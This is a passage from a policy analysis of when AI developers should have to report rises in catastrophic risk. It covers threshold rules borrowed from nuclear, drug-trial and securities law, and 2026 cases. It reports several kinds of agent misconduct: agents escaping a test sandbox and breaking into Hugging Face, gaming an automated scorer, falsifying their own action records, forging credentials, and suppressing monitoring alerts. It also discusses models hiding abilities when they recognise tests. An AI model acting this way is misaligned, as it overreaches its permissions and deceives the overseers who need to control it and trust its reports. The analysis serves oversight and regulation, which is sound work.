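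A fall in the rate of bad behaviour is particularly hard to interpret, because risk could be either falling or rising. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

OpenAI looks for cases in which a model reasons about how it is being graded, rewarded or monitored. It counts a case as "oversight gaming" when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is supposed to show. But the measure covers only the model's written reasoning, so it would miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it.

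In the invented example, suppose a dangerous model recognises the biology test and hides its ability half the time. Its chance of a positive result falls from 80% to 40%. A negative result then lowers the estimated risk from 1.1 to about 0.9 in 10,000, rather than to 0.37 as it would if the model always tried its best. Developers should therefore trust old negative results less when they learn that a model recognises tests, and this alone can raise the estimated risk.

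### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when nearly every new model scores close to the maximum. Further increases in capability then no longer change the score, so a duty that depends on the score stops working.

Saturation can happen quickly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale since September, also succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

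The two Astra models can't be told apart by success rate, but the newer one succeeds faster and at lower cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. An attacker with a fixed budget could afford about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model. A reporting duty that covered the cost of a success as well as the success rate would remain useful for longer after a test is saturated.

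Test designers can also include tasks that nobody expects a model to solve yet, so that the test can still measure improvement in future models. The security company Irregular, for example, tests models on real software at several levels of difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, but that neither solved any "elite" ones.

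AISI says the Zero Energy results show the models' minimum capabilities, since the models might do better with a larger budget or a human helper. The exercise was also easier than some real attacks would be, because the network had no human defenders and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. The results set a lower limit on what the models can do in that network, but they don't set a lower or upper limit on how often the models would succeed elsewhere.

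### Ruling a capability out and failing to find it

AISI had earlier tested Claude Mythos Preview on a weakly defended network. It said afterwards that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*). AISI hadn't found that capability, but none of its tests could rule it out.

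To rule out a capability, a developer needs a test that a dangerous model would almost certainly pass, and testers who have tried hard to make the model pass it. For example, gpt-oss still fell short of human experts at debugging laboratory protocols after extra training aimed at that skill. This is much stronger evidence of a limit than a failure without that training would be.

Very easy tests are good at ruling capabilities out, but only while models fail them. Suppose the developer's older model failed the very easy test in the table, which puts its risk at 0.21 in 10,000. Its new model passes that test but fails the very hard one. Starting from the same 10% chance of uplift, and treating the two tests as independent, the new model's risk is about 0.9 in 10,000. This is roughly four times the older model's risk, although nobody has found that the new model gives serious uplift. The estimate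 is higher because the developer has lost its best evidence of safety, and failing the very hard test is too weak as evidence to replace it.

This is why "cannot rule out" has become a trigger. It lets a developer act on the loss of that evidence without waiting for proof that the model is dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capabilities. Weeks later, it concluded that the model had reached that level. The phrase also suits a reporting duty because a developer can apply it without estimating a yearly probability.

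The phrase has two drawbacks. A developer that tests carelessly can rule out very little, so it would have to report more often than a careful one, unless it overstates what its tests show. And like the capability trigger in Moran's bill, the phrase marks a level, not an increase, so it stays true however much more dangerous the next model is. A drafter who uses it should therefore also require the developer to identify the evidence it can no longer rely on, and to report again if a later test shows that the capability is present or has grown.

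## Setting how large and how certain an increase must be

After a developer uses a test result to update its estimate of risk, someone has to decide whether the change is large enough to report and the evidence for it strong enough. Regulators of nuclear plants, drug trials and stock markets have faced this problem for decades. A drafter can borrow from their rules, but those rules all rely on evidence that frontier AI lacks.

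### Nuclear plants

The owner of a US nuclear plant who wants to change the basis of its licence must show that any added risk is small. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains how it judges this in Regulatory Guide 1.174, whose third revision it announced in January 2018. The main measure is core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the core.

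- If a change adds less than 1 in a million per year, the NRC will consider it without a calculation of the plant's total risk, although signs of a total well above 1 in 10,000 would turn attention to reducing it.
- If it adds between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the owner must reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000.
- If it adds more than 1 in 100,000, the NRC won't normally consider it.

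For accidents that would release a large amount of radioactivity early, every figure is ten times lower.

Suppose two plants each propose a change that would add 5 in a million to its total risk. That is a 25% increase for the first plant, whose total risk is 20 in a million, and a 2.5% increase for the second, whose total is 200 in a million. The NRC would consider the change only at the first plant, because it is stricter with plants that are already more dangerous. A rule based on percentage increases would be stricter with the first plant, even though it is safer.

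The NRC calls the lines between these bands "intentionally blurry" because the calculations are approximate and its staff make the final decision. But an owner with permission to approve its own changes is not allowed to treat a result over the line as acceptable. AI developers usually decide for themselves whether they have anything to report, so they also need a firm line.

A nuclear plant owner can make many smaller changes without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59), the owner needs approval beforehand if a change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of an accident that the plant's safety analysis already covers. The rule doesn't define "minimal" numerically. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* reports that since June 2026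 the NRC has also accepted an industry alternative to these criteria.

Two other criteria in 50.59 don't require estimating a probability. The owner must get approval if a change makes a different type of accident possible, or if it departs from the method of evaluation used in the safety analysis. Both would be useful for AI. For instance, a developer that stopped counting cheating attempts as failures could change a model's score severalfold without changing the model.

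These nuclear rules determine when a change needs approval. They don't cover when an owner must report that an unchanged plant is riskier than it thought. But 50.59 also requires the owner to record why each change it made without approval didn't need it, and to send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. AI developers could similarly record why they decided not to report an increase in risk.

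The NRC's numbers would be harder to copy. The Frontier Model Forum points out that aviation regulators can set limits on risk because they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. Nuclear analysts have similar data on pumps and valves, but the NRC accepts that nobody can yet explicitly assess how a plant's organisational performance affects its risk. That gap is bigger for an AI developer whose safeguards depend on staff noticing what an agent is doing.

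### Drug trials

The American rules for drug trials are the closest model for someone drafting an AI rule, because they govern reporting. *IND safety reporting* (21 CFR 312.32), the rule for investigational new drugs, requires a trial's sponsor to report "any clinically important increase" in the rate of a serious suspected reaction. The baseline is the rate listed in the trial's protocol or in the brochure that the sponsor gives to the doctors running the trial. The sponsor must report the increase within 15 calendar days of determining that the information qualifies.

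The regulation doesn't define "clinically important". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its draft guidance *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021), calls the decision a matter of judgement that depends on the patients, the seriousness of the reaction, the size of the increase, and whether it persists over time and across trials. A sponsor may also set thresholds in advance. The FDA suggests keeping a record of analyses that did not lead to a report, because if it later disagrees with the sponsor, it will look mainly at the sponsor's process and reasoning.

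Sponsors must also report findings from animal or laboratory tests that suggest a significant risk to people, whoever ran the tests. So a drug company with a worrying laboratory result and no victims, like the developer in the opening case, would have to report the result if it suggested such a risk.

Drug trial sponsors can count events, which makes an increase much easier to see. If the brochure lists a serious liver injury in 1% of patients, a trial with 1,000 patients should produce about ten cases. If 25 patients have the injury, the drug is probably riskier than the brochure says, because chance alone would produce that many in fewer than one in 10,000 such trials. A frontier developer can't count catastrophes, but it can count agents that get out of their test environments or attacks that defeat a classifier. A drafter could copy the drug rule almost directly for these events and require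 a report when their rate rises substantially above the rate in the developer's last assessment.

### Securities law

In Basic v. Levinson (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that whether a possible merger is material depends on both how probable it is and how much it would matter to the company. Basic Incorporated had publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger, then agreed to one in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The court rejected the company's argument that merger talks weren't material until the two sides had agreed on price and structure. It cited an earlier case in which negotiations were material even though the merger was not yet probable.

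This helps with the lawyers' disagreement over California's deception clause. One saw a tenfold increase in risk, while another saw the same change as only an extra nine in a million. Basic suggests asking how many people the event would kill. If it would kill 10,000, the increase adds 0.09 expected deaths a year. If it would kill 100 million, the increase adds 900.

The case defines "material" but doesn't create a duty to report, because silence is misleading only when some other rule requires disclosure. It also leaves judges a lot of discretion. The court quoted an advisory committee's view that materiality can't be reduced to a numerical formula, and argued that a rule based on a single fact would always cover too much or too little. Judges can manage without a formula because they can compare earlier merger cases, but AI developers have no similar cases to consult, and the secrecy of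 California's incident reports will slow the accumulation of examples. A numerical threshold is more useful to developers, provided the rule also covers important findings that the threshold misses.

### Ratios and absolute rises

A drafter who wants a numerical threshold can set it as a ratio, such as any doubling of risk, or as an absolute rise, such as 1 in 10,000 per year. Either one gives some poor results when used alone.

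| Change in yearly risk | Report any doubling | Report any rise of at least 1 in 10,000 | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion to 3 in a billion | Report | No report | No report |
| 1 in 100 to 1.2 in 100 | No report | Report | Report |
| 1 in 10 million to 9 in 100,000 | Report | No report | Report |

The ratio rule requires a report about an extra risk of 2 in a billion but not about an extra 2 in 1,000, which is a million times as large. Under it, a regulator would receive many reports of trivial risks that had tripled. The absolute rule handles those two cases correctly but gives no early warning in the last one, where the risk has grown 900-fold. If the risk keeps growing at that pace, the regulator will first hear of it when the danger is already large, and strengthening safeguards or warning hospitals may take months.

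The combined rule requires a report for any rise in risk above 1 in 10,000 and none for a rise below 1 in a million. Between the two, it requires a report only if the risk has at least doubled. The NRC's bands have a similar structure, but their numbers don't apply to AI models because they concern damage to one reactor's core, which might hurt nobody, while a single AI model may have a billion users.

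### How sure the developer must be

A surprising result might come from a scoring error, a lucky run or test answers that leaked into the training data. If the developer reports it and it turns out to be wrong, the report has wasted the developer's time and the regulator's. Call that cost C_false. If the developer says nothing and the result is genuine, people lose the chance to act early. Call that cost C_missed. With a probability p that the increase is real, the developer should report when the expected cost of silence is greater than the expected cost of a needless report:

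p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_false

Rearranging gives the bar:

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_missed)

If missing an increase does 50 times as much harm as filing a needless report, the threshold for reporting is a 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%, probability that risk has increased. A standard of "more likely than not" is right only if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

The factor of 50 could come from these invented figures. In the earlier example with two scenarios, a new evaluation raised the estimate of expected deaths from 1.1 to 3.1 per year. If the regulator would otherwise have learned of this six months later, one extra death would be expected during the delay. If early notice would let people prevent a tenth of that harm, and preventing a death is valued at $10 million, the delay costs $1 million. That is 50 times the cost of a needless notice that takes up $20,000 of staff time at the company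 and the agency.

The probability required for reporting should be lower when the possible increase is larger. It falls to 0.2% for an increase ten times as large and rises to about 17% for one a tenth as large. This approach weighs probability against magnitude, as in Basic.

The bar also has to apply to the chance that the new finding will hold up when the developer checks it fully and will raise the published estimate by the reportable amount. When an estimate is uncertain, there is always some chance that the true risk is far above the published figure. In the earlier biology example, the developer thought before running the test that there was a 10% chance of serious uplift, which would make the risk about nine times its overall estimate. If the 2% bar applied to that possibility, the developer would have had to report on the day of release and every day afterwards.

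### Would regulators drown in reports?

At a bar of 2%, up to 49 of every 50 borderline notices would be false alarms. Critics can cite the FDA, which warns sponsors against "uninformative" reports in its draft guidance and limits urgent reports so that everyone can focus on the important ones.

In drug trials, though, sick patients often have heart attacks or die for reasons unrelated to the drug. A single case is weak evidence that the drug caused harm, so the FDA wants sponsors to compare rates between groups before reporting such events. AI developers should do the same with blocked requests, which are probably just as routine. Surprising evaluation results are much rarer. If ten developers each sent 30 notices a year and each notice took half a day to read, one analyst could read all 300 in 150 working days. Even if every notice had only the minimum 2% chance of being right, about six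 would be right.

The duty can also have two tiers, a notice and a full reassessment. A notice might be a single page that describes the result and what the developer is doing to check it. A reassessment costs far more. If it costs $400,000 and a missed increase still costs $1 million, the same formula sets the threshold for a reassessment at 29%. Most notices would fall below that, and the developer could withdraw them with a short explanation. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese framework with "yellow lines", which give early warning, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk. Those lines determine what protective measures a developer takes, but they could also separate a notice from a full report.

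The low bar makes sense only if a notice has mild consequences. If every notice led the regulator to suspend the model, at a cost of $100 million, the formula would put the bar at 99%. A notice should therefore lead to discussion, and the regulator should wait for stronger evidence before restricting the model, except in an emergency.

### The incentive not to look

A more serious weakness is that if the duty depends on the developer's own estimate, the developer can avoid reporting by not running tests that might raise that estimate. In the biology example, the test had a 26% chance of a positive result. If a report costs the company $5 million in delays and bad publicity, running the test costs an expected $1.3 million on top of the price of the test itself. A bigger fine for hiding results doesn't remove this incentive, because a company that never ran the test has no results to hide.

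Developers have other reasons to test, including their own safety and reputation, so they probably wouldn't stop altogether. They are more likely to choose a shorter test, put less effort into elicitation, or leave a result marked "preliminary" for months, all of which they can do without lying.

One reply is to base some triggers on observable facts instead of estimates, such as a bypass that works on a fixed set of dangerous requests, a beginner's success in a certain laboratory exercise, or a tenfold rise in users. Developers would have little room to dispute whether these had happened. But as the Supreme Court warned, any single fact will cover too much or too little. Computing power used in training, for example, is easy to measure, yet the Frontier Model Forum considers it at best an initial filter because smaller models can also be dangerous.

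The developer also has to learn of the observable facts. The drug-trial rule requires sponsors to promptly review safety information from any source, including unpublished papers and foreign regulators' reports. An AI developer with the same duty couldn't ignore a published bypass on the grounds that its own staff hadn't tested it.

Zhang and colleagues propose that developers run prescribed tests for dangerous capabilities at set intervals, which removes the choice of whether to test. The schedule doesn't determine how hard the testers try, so the rule should require each round to use at least as much computing power and elicitation effort as the previous one. It should also let developers replace tests that have become too easy, so they don't spend money on results that can't change.

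Independent evaluators, like those in Anthropic's draft bill, have less reason than developers to want a reassuring answer. But they need access and time. METR's review of one Risk Report took almost twelve weeks. Independent evaluators are therefore better at checking whether the developer tested properly than at catching a sudden increase in risk.

Whistleblower protection helps only if an employee knows something to report, and nobody can report the result of a test that was never run. She could report that a manager cancelled the test, but California protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger or that the developer has broken the act. Cancelling a test might not meet either condition, unless the company's published framework had promised it. If the law itself required the test, skipping it would be a violation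 she could report.

The cheapest remedy is to reduce what a report costs the company. The drug-trial regulation provides that a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused harm, and Zhang and colleagues note that the EU's Code has a similar principle for serious incidents. If such protection reduced the cost of a report from $5 million to $500,000, the expected cost of running the biology test would fall to $130,000. Of these remedies, scheduled re-testing helps the most because only it makes the developer produce evidence, while the others mostly make existing evidence harder to ignore.

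### When the clock starts

Suppose the biology test finishes on 1 March. An analyst suspects on 3 March that the result matters, a second run confirms it on 20 March, and a committee formally decides on 10 April that the risk has increased. With a 15-day deadline, the report is due on 18 March if the clock starts at suspicion, on 4 April if it starts at confirmation, and on 25 April if it starts at the committee's decision. If the committee postpones its meeting, the 25 April deadline moves back.

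Even an experienced regulator can be unclear about when a reporting deadline starts. Under the drug-trial regulation, the 15 days start when the sponsor determines that information qualifies for reporting, but FDA's web page *IND Application Reporting Safety Reports* counts them from the sponsor's "initial receipt" of the information. For unexpected deaths and life-threatening reactions, the regulation does count from initial receipt, and it allows only seven days. In California, the clock starts when a developer "discovers" an incident. The act doesn't define that word, so a law firm writing on Mondaq advises companies to define it themselves, which could let a company choose a late starting point.

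Starting the clock at suspicion gives staff a reason not to write their suspicions down. New York's wording largely avoids this because the facts can start the clock regardless of what anyone has written. For a possible increase in risk, the clock could start when staff responsible for safety have information that would lead a competent tester to put the chance of a reportable increase above 2%. The later deadline for a full assessment should run from the notice, so that a slow committee can't delay it.

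### An illustrative rule

The rule below covers all five parts of a definition. Its numbers are examples, and a legislature or regulator would have to choose the actual ones.

1. The baseline is the level of risk that the developer last reported to the regulator. It falls when the developer reports a lower estimate, and it carries over to new models, so that small increases can't accumulate unnoticed.
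2. The measure is the chance that a year's use of the developer's models leads to an event with more than 50, 1,000 or 100,000 deaths, even if the deaths come later. It counts safeguards but doesn't subtract the risk that rivals' current models would pose anyway.
3. The size of a reportable rise depends on the severity of the event, as the table below sets out. Three findings are reportable whatever the estimate: a claim that the last assessment relied on has failed, a test can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, or a new type of catastrophe has become possible.
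4. The certainty is a 2% chance that the finding will hold up and meet the size test, or that one of the three listed findings is genuine.
5. The developer must send the regulator a short notice within five days of having the information, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. It then has 30 days to submit a full assessment, or to withdraw the notice with reasons if the chance has fallen below 30%. Twice a year it also sends a summary of its re-tests and of the cases it decided not to report.

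| Event | Too small to report | Report if the risk has at least doubled | Always report |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths | Rise below 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000 | Above 1 in 2,000 |
| More than 1,000 deaths | Rise below 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 20,000 | Above 1 in 20,000 |
| More than 100,000 deaths | Rise below 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 200,000 | Above 1 in 200,000 |

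In the two-scenario example, the developer tripled its estimate for a biological attack that would kill 10,000 people, from 1 to 3 in 10,000 per year. This raised the chance of an event with more than 50 deaths from 11 to 13 in 10,000. That rise of 1 in 5,000 falls in the middle column, and the risk hasn't doubled, so this row doesn't require a report. But the chance of more than 1,000 deaths also rose by 1 in 5,000, which is well above 1 in 20,000, so the developer must report.

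The rule also covers the earlier case in which a slightly lower risk of the biological attack hid a doubled risk of the cyberattack. The chance of more than 50 deaths would rise by almost 1 in 1,000, which the developer would have to report.

Suppose the tripling rests on one surprising test run, which staff see on 1 March, and a competent tester would give the result a 20% chance of being confirmed. The notice is due by 6 March. If the developer sends it that day, the full assessment is due by 5 April. If a second run on 20 March shows that the first result came from a scoring error, the developer withdraws the notice. It will only have had to write a page and run a re-test it would probably have wanted anyway.

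A developer that wants to avoid the full report can still argue about the estimate. It might concede that the biological attack has become more likely, but only by 40%, from 1 to 1.4 in 10,000. That is a rise of 1 in 25,000 and less than a doubling, so nothing in the table would require a report. Outsiders would struggle to prove that the true figure was 3 in 10,000. But if the developer's last assessment relied on the model failing this kind of test, and the model now passes, the developer has to report that change regardless of its risk estimate.

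## The definitions applied to events of 2026

This section applies the definitions to four events of 2026, about which the facts are incomplete. The questions for each event are whether the estimated risk of a catastrophe rose, what the evidence was, which texts required a report, and what the developer disclosed and when. California's act took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's act takes effect only in January 2027 and the federal texts are still bills, so both serve as comparisons. Legal conclusions not attributed to a named official or lawyer are readings of the texts that no authority has confirmed.

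### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity to measure everything the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents exploited software flaws and used login details they had found on the internet to gain administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They also downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, took part.

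Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an automated scorer would mark them, so that they could fool it.

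An agent trying to get a good mark isn't trying to cause a disaster, so the case for a higher risk estimate depends on how many barriers failed. The agents escaped the test environment and obtained passwords, as in the earlier invented example of a precursor. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut them off. If the remaining steps had the same odds as in that example, the intrusion would be a significant precursor, though the real odds might be far lower. But if OpenAI's earlier estimate assumed that the test environment would contain the agents, or that staff would quickly notice an escape, it was too low.

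OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its own misalignment rating in August. OpenAI argues that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the behaviour. If so, the increase in risk would be mostly limited to models in internal use, which California's definition of catastrophic risk also covers.

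### The intrusion and California's deception clause

The intrusion injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the deception clause could have made it reportable in California. Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed the clause in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found every element uncertain. They didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

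Wijk and colleagues largely answer that in their report. At least a fifth of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications the researchers found were small, obvious tests of the technique, though they may have missed subtler ones. The researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

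It is less clear that the deception was aimed at the developer. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. One could argue that deceiving the scorer deceives OpenAI, because the scorer is OpenAI's tool, or that this is ordinary cheating on a test. Other conduct fits the clause better. OpenAI reports that agents forged administrator credentials for one of its internal services and stored altered software there under a trusted name. Both acts deceived OpenAI's own systems. An agent also gave an innocuous description of a malicious change it proposed to Hugging Face's code, but this wouldn't count because the target was another company.

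The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The forged credentials clearly bypassed an access control. The falsified records are a harder case. Staff use those records to monitor agents, but the agents falsified them to get a better mark. If "to subvert" means that subversion must be the purpose, the effect on monitoring may not be enough.

Commentators disagree about whether the act's exclusion for tests applies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the act as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking on a specific task, not an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, since the act excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". It is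 also supported by the test's instructions, which told agents to use one specified weakness and warned that other methods would fail. OpenAI could reply that anyone who sets a hacking task with the safeguards off should expect the model to attack whatever controls it meets. That reply wouldn't cover the incident in May, when an agent in a training run tried to break through the network limits to finish a spreadsheet.

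Arnold and Llerena consider "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest element to satisfy. Autonomous hacking makes a model's actions potentially more harmful, but so do most improvements in capability, and this incident fell far short of mass injury. They also object to the element itself, because a developer often can't tell whether an incident indicates a higher risk until someone has investigated, and the report is supposed to prompt that investigation. The precursor argument would satisfy a loose reading of "demonstrates", but probably not one that requires the conduct itself to prove the increase.

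California's officials decided that no report was due. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local. He doesn't appear to have said which element was missing, and he spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside researchers published their evidence. His statement is the closest thing to an official interpretation of the clause, but it isn't a formal ruling. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act.

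A later disclosure may fit the clause better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the state's lawsuit as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this by deception during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests wouldn't apply, the target was plainly the developer's monitoring, and only the increase in catastrophic risk would remain in dispute. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed a report because such reports are confidential.

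Attorney General Rob Bonta filed that lawsuit on 16 November. Its two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, were still at the allegations stage, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state could win on either without proving that the intrusion was a critical safety incident, so the case may end without anyone interpreting "materially increased".

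### When a report could have come

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the link on 20 July, the day it found the evidence, and told the public on 21 July. If the reporting periods began on 20 July, OpenAI met every deadline in the laws and the EU's Code. But staff had seen earlier signs, which OpenAI "missed and failed to act on", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The dates below come from OpenAI's report, and each is listed with the deadlines that would have applied if the reporting periods had begun that day.

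| What OpenAI's staff had seen | Date | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent using an unapproved message board, and forbidden internet access | About 26 May | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| Agents in a hacking test using an internal service to communicate and move through the network | 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| An administrator-level takeover of that service | 5 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
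| Evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

The attack on Hugging Face's systems began on 11 July. A 72-hour or five-day deadline that started on 27 June or 5 July would have required a report before then, but a 15-day deadline would not. A regulator might not have acted on the report, but an official who had just read about a takeover could have questioned OpenAI's decision to resume its cyber tests on 7 July.

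The table also shows that it can be hard to decide what a company knows. On 27 June, the on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop the test. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the message board's significance at the time. A rule that starts the clock when "the developer" learns something should therefore specify whose knowledge counts. The illustrative rule counts information held by staff responsible for safety, and it would need to count information held by security responders too.

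Under the EU's Code, the break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which requires a first report within five days. It is also grounds for updating the Model Report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The 2025 version of the company's own framework didn't clearly require any disclosure.

The illustrative rule would have required a notice if OpenAI's last assessment relied on the test environment to contain agents. The notice would have been due on 2 July, counting from 27 June. If OpenAI had never claimed in writing that the environment would contain agents, the notice would have depended on its risk estimate, and OpenAI could have argued for weeks about whether a message board changed the probability of a catastrophe.

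### Files on an Australian health portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September.

Between 10 and 40 days passed before the government found out on 10 September, depending on the day in August. OpenAI would have met a 15-day deadline from discovery only if it found out on or after 26 August. New York's 72-hour deadline and the EU Code's five-day deadline would both have expired by 10 September, whatever the date of discovery.

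Some of these deadlines are hypothetical. California required no report, because the access led to no known death or injury and nothing public suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. Even if it had, the report would have gone to the state's emergency office, and the act doesn't require the developer to warn the system's owner. The EU's Code could apply if the access counts as a serious breach and falls within the Commission's jurisdiction. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would matter whether an agent that reads files it shouldn't counts as out of control.

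The delay before discovery was at least a month and possibly three. Shorter reporting deadlines wouldn't have reduced it, because even New York's deadline starts running only when a developer learns the facts, which it can't do from logs nobody has read. A drafter could address this by requiring developers to search their agents' logs for unauthorised access at fixed intervals, just as scheduled re-testing makes companies run tests they would rather avoid.

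Reading health files causes no deaths, so the event by itself hardly changes the chance of a catastrophe. It is mainly useful as part of a count. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's account of the state's complaint. The drug-trial approach would compare that number with the rate in the last assessment. If a developer ran a million agents and expected ten to get out of control, 80 would be an eightfold rise, but if it had expected 100, 80 would be mildly reassuring. Without a stated rate for comparison, readers can't tell from the number whether risk rose, though it does make the Hugging Face attack harder to dismiss as a freak event.

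The count also renews the concern that reports could overwhelm the regulator. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private suit against five AI companies, alleges that developers were investigating dozens and eventually thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. Many of these events may be trivial. If the allegation is even roughly right, a duty to report every loss of control within 72 hours would need a severity scale, or a summary report for minor cases.

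### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June order against Anthropic is a case of a safeguard failing with no known harm. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. To comply, the company had to cut off all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

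Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company said publicly the same day that, as it understood the matter, the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic did not explain until a later account that Amazon researchers had found the bypass, or what they had done with it.

Whether estimated risk rose depends on the measure. The models' abilities hadn't changed, so inherent risk was the same. Fable 5's residual risk rose if the bypass let users do something harmful that the safeguards had been stopping. Anthropic argued that weaker models could do the same work. If so, the increase in marginal risk might be close to zero. The government gave no estimate in its letter. If the Fable bypass was its only concern, it is hard to see why the risk from Mythos 5 would have risen, since that model's trusted partners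 already worked with fewer safeguards.

None of the texts clearly required Anthropic to report the bypass:

- In California, a bypass without injury is not a critical safety incident. People got round the safeguards, so the model deceived nobody.
- The EU's Code would require an updated Model Report only if the bypass materially undermined Anthropic's justification for the release.
- The FRONTIER Act would leave the decision to the outside verifier.
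- Moran's bill covers near misses, but a demonstration by researchers probably isn't one, because no harm was reasonably likely. The bill might still cover the cyber ability that the researchers revealed.
- Anthropic's own policy doesn't treat cyberattacks as a separate threat, and lets it report changes to safeguards in a later Risk Report.

Under the illustrative rule, a notice would have been due if Anthropic's release assessment relied on the safeguards to block this kind of request. The government already knew about the bypass, so the notice would have been useful mainly for its details about which requests got through, how much the model's answers helped, and whether a fix was under way. An official with those details might still have issued the order, but could have weighed them against the researchers' demonstration.

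Anthropic lost two products within hours because of the government's response to a safeguard bypass. A developer that expects the same response has a strong reason to call its next bypass routine and not report it. The government may have had classified reasons for acting so quickly, but a reporting scheme would work better if officials published the severity at which they will restrict a model.

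### Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. On 1 September it concluded that the model had reached that level, and it began a limited release two days later. The public had this information before the release, and no attack was needed to reveal it.

Astra's rating is evidence of higher inherent risk. The residual risk is harder to judge because OpenAI restricted access to the full cyber capabilities and added safeguards.

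California's incident rules required nothing on either date. The act did require a transparency report by the time of release, and the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use might have mentioned Astra earlier. The EU's Code required a Model Report before OpenAI put Astra on the EU market. Moran's bill would have fit the finding most closely, with its seven-day deadline for reporting a serious offensive cyber capability. But the seven days would start only at knowledge or reasonable belief, and "cannot rule out" is weaker than belief, so OpenAI might have been able to wait until 1 September, or close to it.

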